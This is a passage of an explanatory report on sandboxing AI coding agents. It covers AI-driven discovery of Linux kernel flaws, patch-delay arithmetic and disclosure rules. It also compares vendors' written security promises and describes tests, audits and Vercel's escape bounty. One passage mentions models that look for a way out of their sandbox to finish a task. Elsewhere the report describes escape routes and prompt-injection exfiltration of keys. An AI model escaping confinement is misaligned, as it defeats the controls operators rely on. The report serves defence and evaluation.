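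To exploit any of the 948 flaws, an attacker must already be running a program on the machine, as an agent does. The number an agent could use depends on how much of the host's kernel its sandbox exposes.

The whole run cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that contests such as Pwn2Own pay for a similar exploit. The comparison is a bit unfair to people, since a contest prize also has to cover failed attempts and a researcher's salary. OpenAI's figure includes only model fees, not the time its staff and the kernel's maintainers spent checking the results.

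The trend is harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol to exploit 166 kernel flaws at a cost of $513,690. Three months later, after developers had fixed many flaws, a newer model exploited more than five times as many as in July, at less than half the cost per flaw.

### What happened when the kernel exposed less code

Google's kernelCTF contest rewards people for attacking a hardened version of Linux that exposes less kernel code than usual. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's exploits for root access also worked there, along with 25 that leak information. OpenAI's agents therefore had no working route to root in Google's environment for about 98% of the 948 flaws.

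This is the best evidence so far that exposing less code helps against agents, but it probably overstates the benefit. An exploit built for one version of the kernel may fail on another even when the flaw is still reachable, and an attacker targeting Google's version could have adapted it. Contestants had also been attacking Google's environment all year, so Google may already have fixed some of the flaws that could be exploited there. Some of the exploits may have failed because of Google's other protections, which make flaws harder to exploit but don't reduce the amount of exposed code.

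Twenty-one is also a lot compared with the 26 root exploits that contestants had demonstrated in the contest in all of 2026. OpenAI's agents produced theirs in a single run, though against a different target. Dividing the full cost of the run among the 21 exploits gives about $57,600 each, which is 45 times the price on standard Linux but within the range that contests already pay. Agents could still produce kernel exploits despite the smaller attack surface, at about what they cost when people did the work.

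Kernel developers have begun to remove code for the same reason. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, deleted the vme_user driver because AI had found flaws in it. Amazon's engineers did much the same when they left the floppy drive out of Firecracker.

The study also gave some support to people who distrust virtual machines. According to OpenNET, an agent found and exploited a flaw in QEMU, which was isolating the test machines. OpenAI had set out to search the kernel, so the QEMU finding was largely a by-product.

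### How many of the flaws have fixes

The agents only proposed fixes for the nearly 1,000 flaws that Leong says OpenAI "found and fixed". OpenAI's staff still had to check each patch before sending it to the kernel's maintainers, who decided whether to accept it.

Radar Digital reports that after ten days of running the system and analysing the results, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43. People were discussing 299 in public, which agrees with the share of a third given by Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 545 flaws, or 57%, had no public sign of a repair. Some of the 61 fixes came from Linux developers who had found the flaws independently.

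If developers kept merging about six fixes a day, the other 887 would take almost five months. This estimate is crude because the first fixes may have been easier, or the pace may have risen once people knew what was coming. OpenAI says maintainers "are moving quickly". It had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious flaws.

A merged fix protects users only after distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat copy it into the kernel versions they support and operators install the new kernel, which usually requires restarting the machine. So at most about 61 fixes could have been protecting any users when the ten days ended, and probably fewer were.

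### The arithmetic of patch delay

A simple rule connects the speed of discovery with the speed of repair:

average number of open flaws = (relevant flaws that become known per day) × (average patch delay in days)

Little's law gives the average number of customers in a shop from how many arrive per hour and how long each one stays. A flaw is "relevant" here if the agent could reach it and use it to escape, and "open" if it is known but this particular machine does not have the fix.

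Suppose four relevant flaws become known each month and an operator takes 21 days to install each fix. On average, 4 × 21/30 = 2.8 known flaws are unpatched at any time. If agents make discovery ten times faster and the operator changes nothing, the average rises to 28. To get back to 2.8, the operator would have to install fixes in about two days.

| Relevant flaws per month | Patch delay | Open flaws on average | Share of time with at least one open |
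|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 days | 2.8 | 94% |
| 40 | 21 days | 28 | Practically all |
| 40 | 2.1 days | 2.8 | 94% |
| 4 | 2.1 days | 0.28 | 24% |
| 0.9 (2.2% of 40) | 21 days | 0.6 | 46% |

The last column assumes that flaws become known at random and independently of each other. That column matters more than the average because an agent needs only one open flaw. In this example, the operator was exposed 94% of the time even before discovery sped up. Finding flaws ten times faster gives the agent more of them to choose from and makes its work easier. To be free of open flaws even half the time, the operator would need to install fixes within about five days at the old rate of discovery, and within about half a day at the new one.

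The bottom row uses the share of exploits that worked in Google's environment. If an operator could make 98% of kernel flaws useless to the agent, exposure would be lower than before the tenfold increase in discovery, even if patching stayed just as slow. The 98% is optimistic, but even a 90% reduction would cancel the tenfold increase. Exposing less code also protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet, which patching cannot do.

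A patch delay of two days is harder to achieve than it sounds. An operator who updates every machine once a week adds three and a half days, on average, to the time the distribution needs to prepare the fix. A company that starts a fresh virtual machine for each agent can easily give it an up-to-date guest kernel, but the company still has to update the host, which may mean moving other customers' work first.

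The rule leaves out flaws that are not yet public. All 948 flaws were in the kernel before OpenAI's agents found them, and criminals or governments may have been using a few. After discovery, many people know about a flaw that perhaps only a handful knew about before, until a fix removes it. A burst of discovery could therefore make operators less safe for some months and safer afterwards, provided that it is a burst and not a permanent rate of 40 flaws a month.

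### What kernel maintainers say about the load

Developers must write and review fixes before operators can install them, and this work is straining Linux's maintainers. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that in August Torvalds called oversized test releases part of a "new normal" and attributed the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quoted maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) links AI to the steep rise in recorded flaws shown in a graph Kroah-Hartman published.

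The kernel's developers give an official identifier to almost any fix that might affect security, so 2,000 identifiers do not mean 2,000 ways to take over a machine. It is also unclear how much of the work comes from AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that nobody had checked Torvalds' half-serious explanation that AI was behind one large test release, although the kernel already has a tag that could settle the question.

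By November, Torvalds was more hopeful. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him on BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads BPF's development, had told him that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true", but thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

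Individual reviewers sounded less positive. The same month, Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, stopped offering general reviews outside the areas he maintains. He told The Register that AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review". Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a reviewer's complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". A person has to read all of these submissions, both the repairs and the noise.

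Commercial software makers are releasing far more fixes too. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and a record 974 in September, and Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month. These companies can hire more engineers, but their customers still have to test and install every fix. The Register reports that attackers are increasingly targeting flaws that AI has found.

### Secrecy when several people find the same flaw

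New rules for reporting security flaws in Linux are meant to protect the maintainers' time. According to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, newcomers must send one report and wait for confirmation that it is in good shape before sending more. A report will probably be dropped if its sender leaves the maintainers' questions unanswered for more than seven days.

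Flaws found with the help of AI are now treated as public from the start. The reporter posts the fix on the open mailing lists, where other developers and automated systems can test it. The reporter sends the code that triggers the flaw privately to the maintainers and leaves out of the published description how to exploit it. The reasoning is that several researchers using AI tend to find the same flaw within a single day, so others are probably already working on an exploit and secrecy would only delay the repair.

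If that is right, the rules make sense, but they have a downside for operators. A capable attacker can often work out a flaw by studying its fix, and the fix now appears on the lists before any distribution has shipped it, so the patch delay starts earlier. The developers are betting that open testing will help operators, by shortening the wait for a fix, more than it helps attackers.

OpenAI and its partners made the opposite choice for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordinated work on two critical flaws before the public announcement. The security company Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has based a five-stage plan on this experience, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

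Wiz's discovery illustrates what the kernel developers worry about. For two months, the safety of PHP sites depended on no attacker finding the same flaws. But the partners had a reason to wait, because companies such as Cloudflare, which handle traffic for many websites, could prepare to block attacks before the announcement. No outside company can filter attacks on most kernel flaws of the kind OpenAI studied, because those attacks happen inside the machine.

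### Do flaws run out?

Whether the current burst ends depends on an older dispute. Repairing a flaw makes software noticeably safer only if the supply of flaws is limited enough for repairs to reduce it. Otherwise, attackers can simply move on to the next one. (The honeymoon effect that Clark and colleagues found concerns how soon the first flaws appear, not whether they ever stop.)

Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, used a US government database of published flaws to test whether researchers were using up a limited supply. If they were, they should find fewer flaws in a given program as it ages. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods. Rescorla argued that if a program has a huge number of flaws, attackers will probably never come across the particular one a researcher has just found. Publishing the flaw alerts them to it,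 and many users never install the fix, so finding and publishing flaws might do more harm than good.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) replied in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD. They used its source code to find when each flaw was introduced, which gave them better dates than a database of reports could. Their data covered 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the reported flaws, 62% predated the study period, and people reported fewer of these old flaws over time. The decline was statistically strong but slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the old flaws.

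The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla could easily have missed a decline as slow as OpenBSD's in his data. OpenBSD's developers are also unusually careful about security, so other software may improve more slowly or not at all. Neither study measured how hard people were searching for flaws. Reports of old flaws in OpenBSD may have become rarer partly because researchers had moved on to newer code.

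In 2026, Anthropic reported that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest it mentions was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw must have entered the code around 1999, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it. At least one flaw that people couldn't find therefore remained in the code while the ones they could find were getting scarcer.

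So it probably makes more sense to ask whether a particular way of searching runs out of flaws to find. OpenAI's two runs fit this idea, since the next model found far more flaws even after developers had three months to fix what GPT-5.6 Sol could find. Each stronger model may find a new supply of flaws, at least for a while. GPT-6 Cyber may also have many left to find, because the scouts skipped 93% of the kernel's code.

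### What mass discovery changes

Finding many flaws makes it easier to estimate how many are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next catch, and the same method can be applied to flaws. Suppose two independent searches of the same code each find 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the total is probably about 100 × 100/50 = 200. If only 5 are the same, it is probably about 2,000.

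The kernel developers' premise is that several researchers find the same flaw within a day. If the searches were independent, that much overlap would suggest a limited number of flaws. But many researchers use the same few models, which may search the same places and miss the same flaws, so the number seems smaller than it is. The overlap mainly measures how many flaws today's agents find easily. That may be the more useful number for the next year or so, since attackers will be using similar agents.

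Frequent rediscovery also undermines Rescorla's argument against publishing, which depends on attackers rarely finding the same flaw independently. If they are likely to find it within days, keeping quiet protects hardly anyone, and the owner's best chance is to repair it first. Agents have therefore strengthened the case for repair, even if flaws never run out, and made slow repair much more dangerous.

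A fairly cheap experiment could show whether repairs are reducing the supply of flaws. Once maintainers have dealt with the 948 flaws, OpenAI could run the same model on the same code again with the same budget. If it found far fewer new flaws, there would be fewer left that this model can find. A run with a newer model would then show how many flaws the old one had missed. BPF would be a good place to start, because Starovoitov thinks fixes there are already ahead of reports. That doesn't prove that flaws are running out, since developers can also get ahead by working faster.

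Meanwhile, changes to the code add new flaws. In OpenBSD, 38% of the reported flaws entered the code after the study began. A repair can also introduce a mistake or close only part of a hole, as happened with Java and vm2. When reviewers like Stoakes cut back because of the volume, new kernel code gets less attention from people who know it well. The kernel could then gain new flaws about as fast as agents remove the old ones.

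## What the makers of a mechanism promise in writing

To judge whether a mechanism failed a test, we have to know what it was supposed to do. Suppose a program in a virtual machine uses the processor's cache to work out how busy another customer is. A tester may call this a leak, and the maker may answer that side channels were never covered. They can settle the disagreement only by checking a document written before the test.

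A maker's written security promise has to cover five points. The maker should name the attacker and say what that attacker can already do at the start. The maker should also state the protected property precisely enough that a test could disprove it, as in "confined code cannot write outside this directory" rather than "the agent runs safely". The promise has to specify the configuration (versions, settings and the state of the host) and list the exclusions. It should also explain how the maker handles flaws, including which reports count and how users will hear about repairs.

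### Five older mechanisms

| Mechanism | Attacker | Property | Configuration | Main exclusions | Handling of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | A malicious customer in the guest | Customers on one server stay apart | A well-configured Linux host | Safe storage of logs | Public notices |
| gVisor | Untrusted programs that attack the kernel | Confined code reaches little of the host's kernel | Depends on file and network options | Hardware side channels, exhausted resources | Disclosure process and continuous automated testing |
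| QEMU | A malicious guest; hostile files, devices and network traffic | The guest cannot take over QEMU or reach other guests | Hardware acceleration and a listed machine type | Pure emulation, many crashes | Official identifiers only for parts marked "secure" |
| bubblewrap | The calling program decides | The calling program decides | The caller's arguments | Mistakes in the caller's policy | Policy flaws go to the caller |
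| sandbox-exec | Someone who exploits a flaw in a confined program | Less damage | No policy language documented for outside developers | Other access controls still needed | No support for custom policies |

Firecracker's threat model suits agents because it treats customers' workloads as malicious. AWS also lists as a principle that customers cannot disable the barriers by mistake, but "customers" here means the people whose code runs in the guest. A company that runs agents on its own Firecracker servers is in Amazon's position and can make such mistakes. Firecracker's README warns that security "depends on a well configured Linux host operating system". The host setup guide calls it "highly recommended" to use the jailer, a companion program that strips the Firecracker process of privileges. The guide also leaves log storage to the operator, because a guest can influence how much Firecracker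 writes to the logs.

In an old notice on Openwall's security mailing list, Firecracker's maintainers said that if a host was set up as that guide recommends, an attacker who exploited a newly repaired flaw would control an unprivileged process inside a chroot and several namespaces, behind a seccomp filter. They gave no such assurance to operators who had skipped the setup. The jailer can have flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) announced one in January that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

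gVisor's developers promise less than the word "sandbox" may suggest. gVisor's *Security Model* describes an "additional defense" against attacks on kernel bugs, and leaves hardware side channels and exhausted resources to the host. It also states design rules that an outsider can check in the source code. For example, gVisor never passes a confined program's system call directly to the host. Other limits depend on the settings. One option determines whether the substitute kernel can open files on the host, and another whether it can create network connections there. A tester therefore has to know which options a product uses, and "runs in gVisor" doesn't say.

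gVisor's developers also reject the common ranking that puts virtual machines on top. They argue that virtualization hardware alone makes a system neither more nor less secure, because the result depends on what the host exposes to the guest.

QEMU's developers state the limits of their security promise most clearly. Their policy covers only guests that run on the real processor with hardware support, on certain simulated machine types. When QEMU imitates the processor in software, users "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation". Maydell (2025) explains in *docs/system/security* that much of the code is old and was written without malicious guests in mind, and that the project lacks the resources to "audit, fix and defend it".

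A developer who runs an agent in a simulated Intel machine on an Arm laptop gets a working virtual machine with its own kernel but no security promise, because QEMU has to imitate the Intel processor in software. QEMU can warn about parts that are not marked "secure" or refuse to use them, but by default it accepts them.

The policy also has a gap for nested virtual machines, where one runs inside another. The developers intend to stop the inner guest from breaking into the outer one. But for now they will not treat certain bugs in the physical host's QEMU process as security flaws, even when the inner guest's kernel can trigger them. The gap concerns setups that assign a physical device to the guest, so it will not affect most agents, but an operator who relies on two layers should check whether their setup does this.

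Bubblewrap's maintainers do not promise a particular sandbox. In their policy, they call bubblewrap "a toolkit for constructing sandbox environments" and say the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed". For agents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Zed write those arguments, so they have to define the security model. The maintainers' position is reasonable for a small program (version 0.11.0 has about 4,500 lines of C) that some people use only to rearrange files, but a buyer learns very little from an agent vendor who writes "we use bubblewrap".

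### Relying on a mechanism that Apple has deprecated

Agent vendors have the weakest written assurances on the Mac. They use Seatbelt through the sandbox-exec command, which Apple's *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* marks as deprecated. Apple advises developers to adopt App Sandbox instead, but that feature is meant for applications. Apple's *SANDBOX(7)* (2010) says Seatbelt is meant to limit the damage "in the event that a vulnerability is exploited" and does not replace other access controls.

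The policy language is a bigger problem than the label. Lovelace (2025), in *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, reported that a long policy crashed sandbox-exec. Lovelace works on Lix, a tool for building software, and wanted to limit each build to the files it needed. An Apple support engineer replied that this use was "unsupported" and that the language "has never been documented for third-party use". The engineer agreed that browsers rely on the same library, and suggested filing a bug and trying App Sandbox.

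Apple can therefore change the mechanism without breaking a promise to agent vendors. According to *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a user's report on Cursor's forum, commands run through the Mac's standard shell stopped working in Cursor's sandbox on macOS 26. Cursor's policy blocked the shell from reading hardware information it needed. The report mentions what appears to be the same problem in Claude Code. The failure did not let anything escape the sandbox, but it gives developers a strong reason to turn the sandbox off.

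Apple went further with macOS 27. Its manual now says that programs built for the new system "will be killed" if they try to use the old ready-made policies. Janiyan (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, found that OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, no longer compiled with its Mac sandbox. Codex supplies its own policy, so this change need not affect it. Ingo Schwarze maintains mandoc, which displays manual pages on the Mac. Schwarze (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, reports deleting its Seatbelt support, partly because code for a sandbox that switches itself off may give users "a false sense of security".

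### What agent vendors promise on top

A vendor can honestly promise more than a mechanism's maker does if the vendor does the work the maker left undone. Bubblewrap's maintainers expect vendors to do this. OpenAI can write a policy for bubblewrap, test it, and take responsibility for the result. It cannot do the same for Seatbelt, because only Apple can fix Seatbelt or document its policy language.

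OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same promise on every system, telling Codex users that they are trusting the agent to operate "inside enforced limits". *Agent approvals & security* is much more careful. It lists the default limits in detail, down to the project subdirectories that stay read-only, and says a network check "reduces" one kind of attack without eliminating it. It also warns about prompt injection, but never says whether the sandbox is meant to stop a program that attacks the kernel. A tester who escaped through a kernel flaw could not tell from these pages whether OpenAI had promised to prevent the escape.

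Anthropic's deployment guide has a short threat model, which covers unintended actions caused by prompt injection or the model's own errors. The guide does not mention an agent that looks for a way out in order to finish its task, although Anthropic has seen its models do this. It rates Anthropic's own sandbox software, which is built on bubblewrap and Seatbelt, as "Good (secure defaults)", and says a kernel flaw "could theoretically enable escape". OpenAI's agents exploited 948 such flaws in one run, so "theoretically" understates the risk, even if a sandboxed agent could reach only some of them.

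The guide is more useful on network limits. By default, Anthropic's proxy checks only the name of the server a program asks for and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so confined code may be able to reach servers outside the approved list. Anthropic tells anyone who needs a stronger guarantee to use a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, though a buyer might take "secure defaults" to describe it. According to Anthropic, even when a developer has turned the sandbox on, Claude Code runs commands without it if it can't start because a component is missing or the system does not support it. A setting can make the program exit instead. Schwarze objected to similar behavior in mandoc. Codex warns the user at startup when bubblewrap is missing or cannot create a user namespace, but OpenAI does not say in its guide whether commands then run unprotected.

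OpenAI's guide recommends trying the AppArmor rule for bubblewrap first. If that doesn't solve the problem, the user can, as a last resort, lift Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces for the whole machine. The guide doesn't mention the downsides of this for the rest of the machine.

The documentation for the coding agent CodeBuddy Code makes the boldest promise, that "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure" even if an attacker succeeds with prompt injection. None of the five makers above promises anything like that. The same page advises users to understand the sandbox's limitations and combine it with other rules, which would hardly be necessary if the promise were literally true. Anthropic is more realistic in its comparison of sandboxing options, writing that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but "does not eliminate risk".

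agent-sandbox, a small project with no product to sell, does better than any of these vendors. It confines coding agents on computers that many researchers share. Its *Security Policy* says the software "comes with no guarantees" but answers nearly every question a tester could have. For each threat, it rates the protection from bubblewrap, Landlock and a third mechanism, Firejail, as hard, partial or none. For example, bubblewrap hides other processes from the agent, but Landlock does not. The policy also states plainly that the network stays open. The maintainers promise to acknowledge reports within 72 hours and assess them within a week.

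In its ratings, "hard" means that the kernel enforces the limit, so a single kernel flaw could undo many of the hard protections at once. The claim that an agent "cannot weaken the isolation" from inside also assumes that the kernel has no such flaw. Readers can still identify this assumption and test the other claims.

### Reports that do not count

Rules about which reports count also determine what the public record contains. OpenAI's bounty rules, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, exclude running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox because this is "an intended product feature". A researcher has to show that code ran outside the sandbox. The rule is sensible, since any user can get the model to run Python inside it. The rules also explained how to tell when code is running inside the sandbox, and Willison found them more useful than the official documentation.

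A similar rule can exclude too much. Anthropic had a defensible reason to turn down Armadin's report about Cowork, since that attack started outside the sandbox. But excluding every flaw that requires "local code execution" would rule out almost anything an agent could do, because an agent runs code on the machine from its first command. The vendor has to specify where the code runs. agent-sandbox's policy gets this right by counting any flaw that lets "an agent (or attacker)" bypass a protection the project claims to enforce.

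If a bug lets only the guest's administrator crash QEMU, QEMU's developers call the crash self-inflicted and don't treat it as a security flaw. If an ordinary account in the guest can trigger the same crash, they may. This distinction works well for one agent in one virtual machine, but less well when an operator runs several agents in the same guest and lets one of them be root. That agent could stop the others through a bug that QEMU's developers would fix only as routine work.

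Projects have different rules for what counts as a security flaw, which makes it hard to compare mechanisms by their number of recorded flaws. Linux developers give an official identifier to almost any fix that might affect security, while QEMU's developers usually give none to low-severity flaws. Bubblewrap's record looks shorter partly because its maintainers attribute some flaws to the programs that call it, as they did in 2017 with a flaw that let a Flatpak application send input to the terminal that had started it. An escape from chroot or Node's vm module need not count as a flaw at all, because the documentation for both says they don't provide security.

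A mechanism's record of security flaws can change even when its code does not. Until Maydell's change in October 2025, QEMU's security promise covered any machine type that could use hardware acceleration. Developers wanted to add acceleration for a simulated development board, but did not want to defend all its devices against malicious guests. The policy now lists the covered types, so a bug in any other type counts as an ordinary bug, not a security flaw. This is honest and probably wise, but anyone who counts QEMU's security flaws by year should know that the definition changed.

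### Repairs without a notice

Some flaws stay out of the record because the maker repairs them without telling anyone. The clearest agent case is a flaw in Claude Code's network limits. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* (2026), the researcher Aonan Guan found that code inside the sandbox could connect to servers that were not on the approved list. An attacker who also used prompt injection could have sent out passwords and cloud keys. The flaw was in the product from October 20, 2025 until Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on March 31, 2026.

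Anthropic published the corrected code on March 27 but issued no security announcement, and the flaw got no official identifier. Guan reported it on April 3, after the fix, so someone else had presumably noticed it first. Most users could not have learned of it until Guan's account appeared on May 20. Daily Security Review's article is second-hand, relies heavily on Guan, and includes no explanation from Anthropic. It would be unfair to infer a general policy of silence from this case, since other Claude Code flaws have entries in the US government's vulnerability database.

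A maker can have good reasons not to announce a flaw. A notice can lead attackers to machines that have not been updated. A maker with few staff may prefer to spend the time on repairs, and QEMU's developers say they fix low-severity flaws "as routine bugs when time allows". Neither reason fits the Claude Code case well. Anthropic is not short of staff, and the corrected code was already public, so an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing versions while most operators knew nothing about it. For 50 days, a company that had held back the update had no particular reason to install it quickly.

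OpenAI and Amazon have published short notices. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* records a flaw in which Codex could base the sandbox's boundary on a location the model had generated. It lists 0.39.0 as the repaired version, with an instruction to update earlier versions immediately. OpenAI has since added a *Security Policy* (2026) for reporting flaws in Codex. The policy is only a few sentences long and refers researchers to the bounty company Bugcrowd, where OpenAI keeps the detailed rules.

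### Questions for a buyer

Someone choosing a sandbox for agents should look for written answers to these questions before paying for any tests.

| Question | What a missing answer implies |
|---|---|
| Does the maker assume that the agent itself may attack, and with which rights? | The promise may cover only accidents |
| What exactly can confined code never read, change or reach? | No test result can contradict the maker |
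| Which versions, host settings and options does the promise cover? | The buyer may be running something the maker never meant to defend |
| What happens if the sandbox cannot start, or a command fails inside it? | Commands may run unprotected |
| Which dangers are left out, and who handles them? | The buyer has to handle them |
| Does the maker of the underlying mechanism support this use? | An update may break the sandbox, and nobody may owe a repair |
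| Which reports count as flaws, and does the maker announce every repair? | A short list of known flaws says little about safety |

When a maker's documentation leaves a question unanswered, the buyer has to find the answer by experiment, and may have to do so again after every update. That is unrealistic for a company with a few laptops, so it should probably prefer a modest promise with clear limits to a stronger one that nobody can check. Sparse documentation doesn't prove that a mechanism is weak, however. Apple has documented little about Seatbelt's policies, yet none of the agent escapes Pillar Security reported came from a flaw in Seatbelt itself.

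## What tests can show about a mechanism

Once a maker has promised something specific, other people can test the promise. They can check the policy, read the code, feed it random input, have paid outsiders or agents attack the mechanism, or try to prove that an attack is impossible. A mechanism can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a buyer needs to know which ones it passed.

### Conformance tests

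A conformance test runs a list of actions inside the sandbox and compares the results with the policy. On a developer's laptop, the tester might have the agent write one file in the project directory and one outside it, then contact one approved server and one unapproved server. The sandbox should allow the write inside the project and the connection to the approved server, and block the other two actions. The list should include permitted actions because developers switch off a sandbox that blocks ordinary work.

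A pass means that this version of the mechanism, with these settings, enforced the policy against everything the tester thought to try. Many of the denylists that Chen and Lin found fragile would pass a short test because they block the best-known commands. Testers can find more commands to try by asking a language model for alternatives, as Chen and Lin did.

Even a short test would have prevented some of this year's failures. For example, one attempt to reach the internet from inside Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises would have shown that they were online.

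The test has to run commands the same way the agent does, because Claude Code may retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The tester should also disable part of the sandbox and check that the agent stops instead of continuing unprotected. Most of Pillar's findings involved programs outside the sandbox that trusted the agent's files. The tester can check for this by making harmless changes to the project's settings files and watching whether anything outside the sandbox acts on them. An update can change any of these results, so it makes sense to script the whole test and rerun it after every update.

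### Random testing and code coverage

A fuzzer is a program that feeds random or partly random input to other software and monitors it for failures. Many fuzzers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their inputs have run, and build new inputs from those that reached new code. A fuzzer that never runs the code of QEMU's floppy controller cannot find the VENOM flaw in it. But even full coverage doesn't prove that code is safe, because a flaw in a line that the fuzzer has run many times may appear only with a particular value or order of events.

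A formula named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough idea of how much a fuzzer has left to discover:

chance that the next input causes a new behaviour ≈ (behaviours seen exactly once) ÷ (inputs tried)

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs, and 50 behaviours have turned up only once. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is then about 5 in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would still see something new about every 200 seconds, so its operator shouldn't stop yet. This estimate holds only if future inputs come from the same source as past ones. An attacker chooses inputs on purpose and may go straight to a case that the fuzzer would need years to reach.

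The fuzzer also has to detect failures. A crash is obvious, but a program that leaks a little of the host's memory may keep running. Testers can use a special build of the software that reports any invalid use of memory. This won't reveal a firewall rule that allows the wrong connection, because the program is then doing what its code specifies.

A long test run with high coverage is good evidence against simple memory errors in the code it covered, but weak evidence about anything else. gVisor's developers test continuously, which gives better evidence than a single run before release because any later change can add a flaw.

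### Independent audits

Auditors can notice design mistakes that no fuzzer would detect. For example, an auditor reading the design of Cowork for the Mac could have asked why root inside the virtual machine needed write access to the whole file system.

A clean audit means that the auditors, after a limited time, knew of no serious flaws remaining in the version they examined. The audit report should therefore list the version, the parts examined, the number of working days and the flaws the maker has since fixed. The maker usually picks and pays the auditors, so a buyer should be suspicious of a one-page summary.

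The main limit on auditing a sandbox is the amount of code. A competent programmer can read all of bubblewrap's code but not all of the Linux kernel's, which enforces the restrictions that bubblewrap sets up. So even a thorough audit of bubblewrap covers only a small part of the code that protects the laptop. Agents can read far more than people, but even OpenAI's search in October left out most of the kernel.

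### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

A public bounty pays outsiders who find flaws, so the maker doesn't have to guess who might find one. Vercel ran its challenge through the bounty company HackerOne from August 18 to September 1, 2026.

Vercel assumed that the attacker already controlled everything inside the microVM, including the guest's kernel. It offered prizes for escaping to the host, reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox, and defeating the firewall, which runs on the host, where the guest cannot switch it off. Escaping the container inside the microVM did not qualify, because Vercel uses that container for convenience, not security.

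| Severity | Prize |
|---|---|
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |

The highest prize was for reading or changing another customer's data, and twenty such prizes would have used up the $1 million pool. Vercel paid once for each underlying flaw. It required a live demonstration and rejected reports based only on code review, so every paid report involved an attack that crossed a real boundary. But a researcher who spotted a dangerous mistake and could not exploit it within two weeks would have earned nothing.

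Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wanted to learn what the strongest AI models could do against real safeguards, according to The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*. Vercel's chief technology officer had already used an open model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape.

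*PwnEscape*, by Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai, reports one critical finding in the final tally. Yibelo found the flaw in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, which runs beneath Firecracker. Code inside a guest could use it to read the host's memory, crash the host or take control of it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the results.

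Yibelo read host memory on Vercel's production service, which Vercel confirmed, but crashed and took over hosts only in a laboratory, on machines set up to match Vercel's. According to Vercel, none of the reports it received showed access to customers' own data, and nobody has reported a real attack that used the flaw.

The laboratory result is still worrying. Attempting the takeover on a live host could have taken down every sandbox on it, so a responsible researcher had good reason not to. Some difference between the laboratory and Vercel's servers might have stopped the takeover, but an operator shouldn't count on that.

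This is also one of the clearest cases for the failure view. According to The Hacker News, pwn.ai found no misconfiguration and considered the sandbox better protected than is usual in the industry, yet people working with an agent still got through. Firecracker itself did not fail, but it cannot protect customers without a sound kernel underneath. An audit limited to Firecracker's code could not have found the flaw. Vercel's challenge exposed it because Vercel paid for crossing the boundary, no matter whose code was at fault.

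Earlier tests had not revealed the flaw. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, reports that Firecracker had withstood the attempt by Vercel's technology chief and, a month before the flaw was confirmed, a similar test.

### From the finding to the repair

Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Rauch announced the flaw on October 3. Rauch called it a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and said it was in KVM rather than the networking code. Firerun also repeats a report that Yibelo received $50,000.

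According to *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026), Linux developers merged a fix on October 14, eleven days after the announcement and 43 days after the challenge closed. The technical details appeared on October 15, and a day later AlmaLinux, a free Linux distribution, had repaired kernels ready for testing. The Hacker News describes the fix as deliberately partial, and the fix's author calls it "a defence in depth measure".

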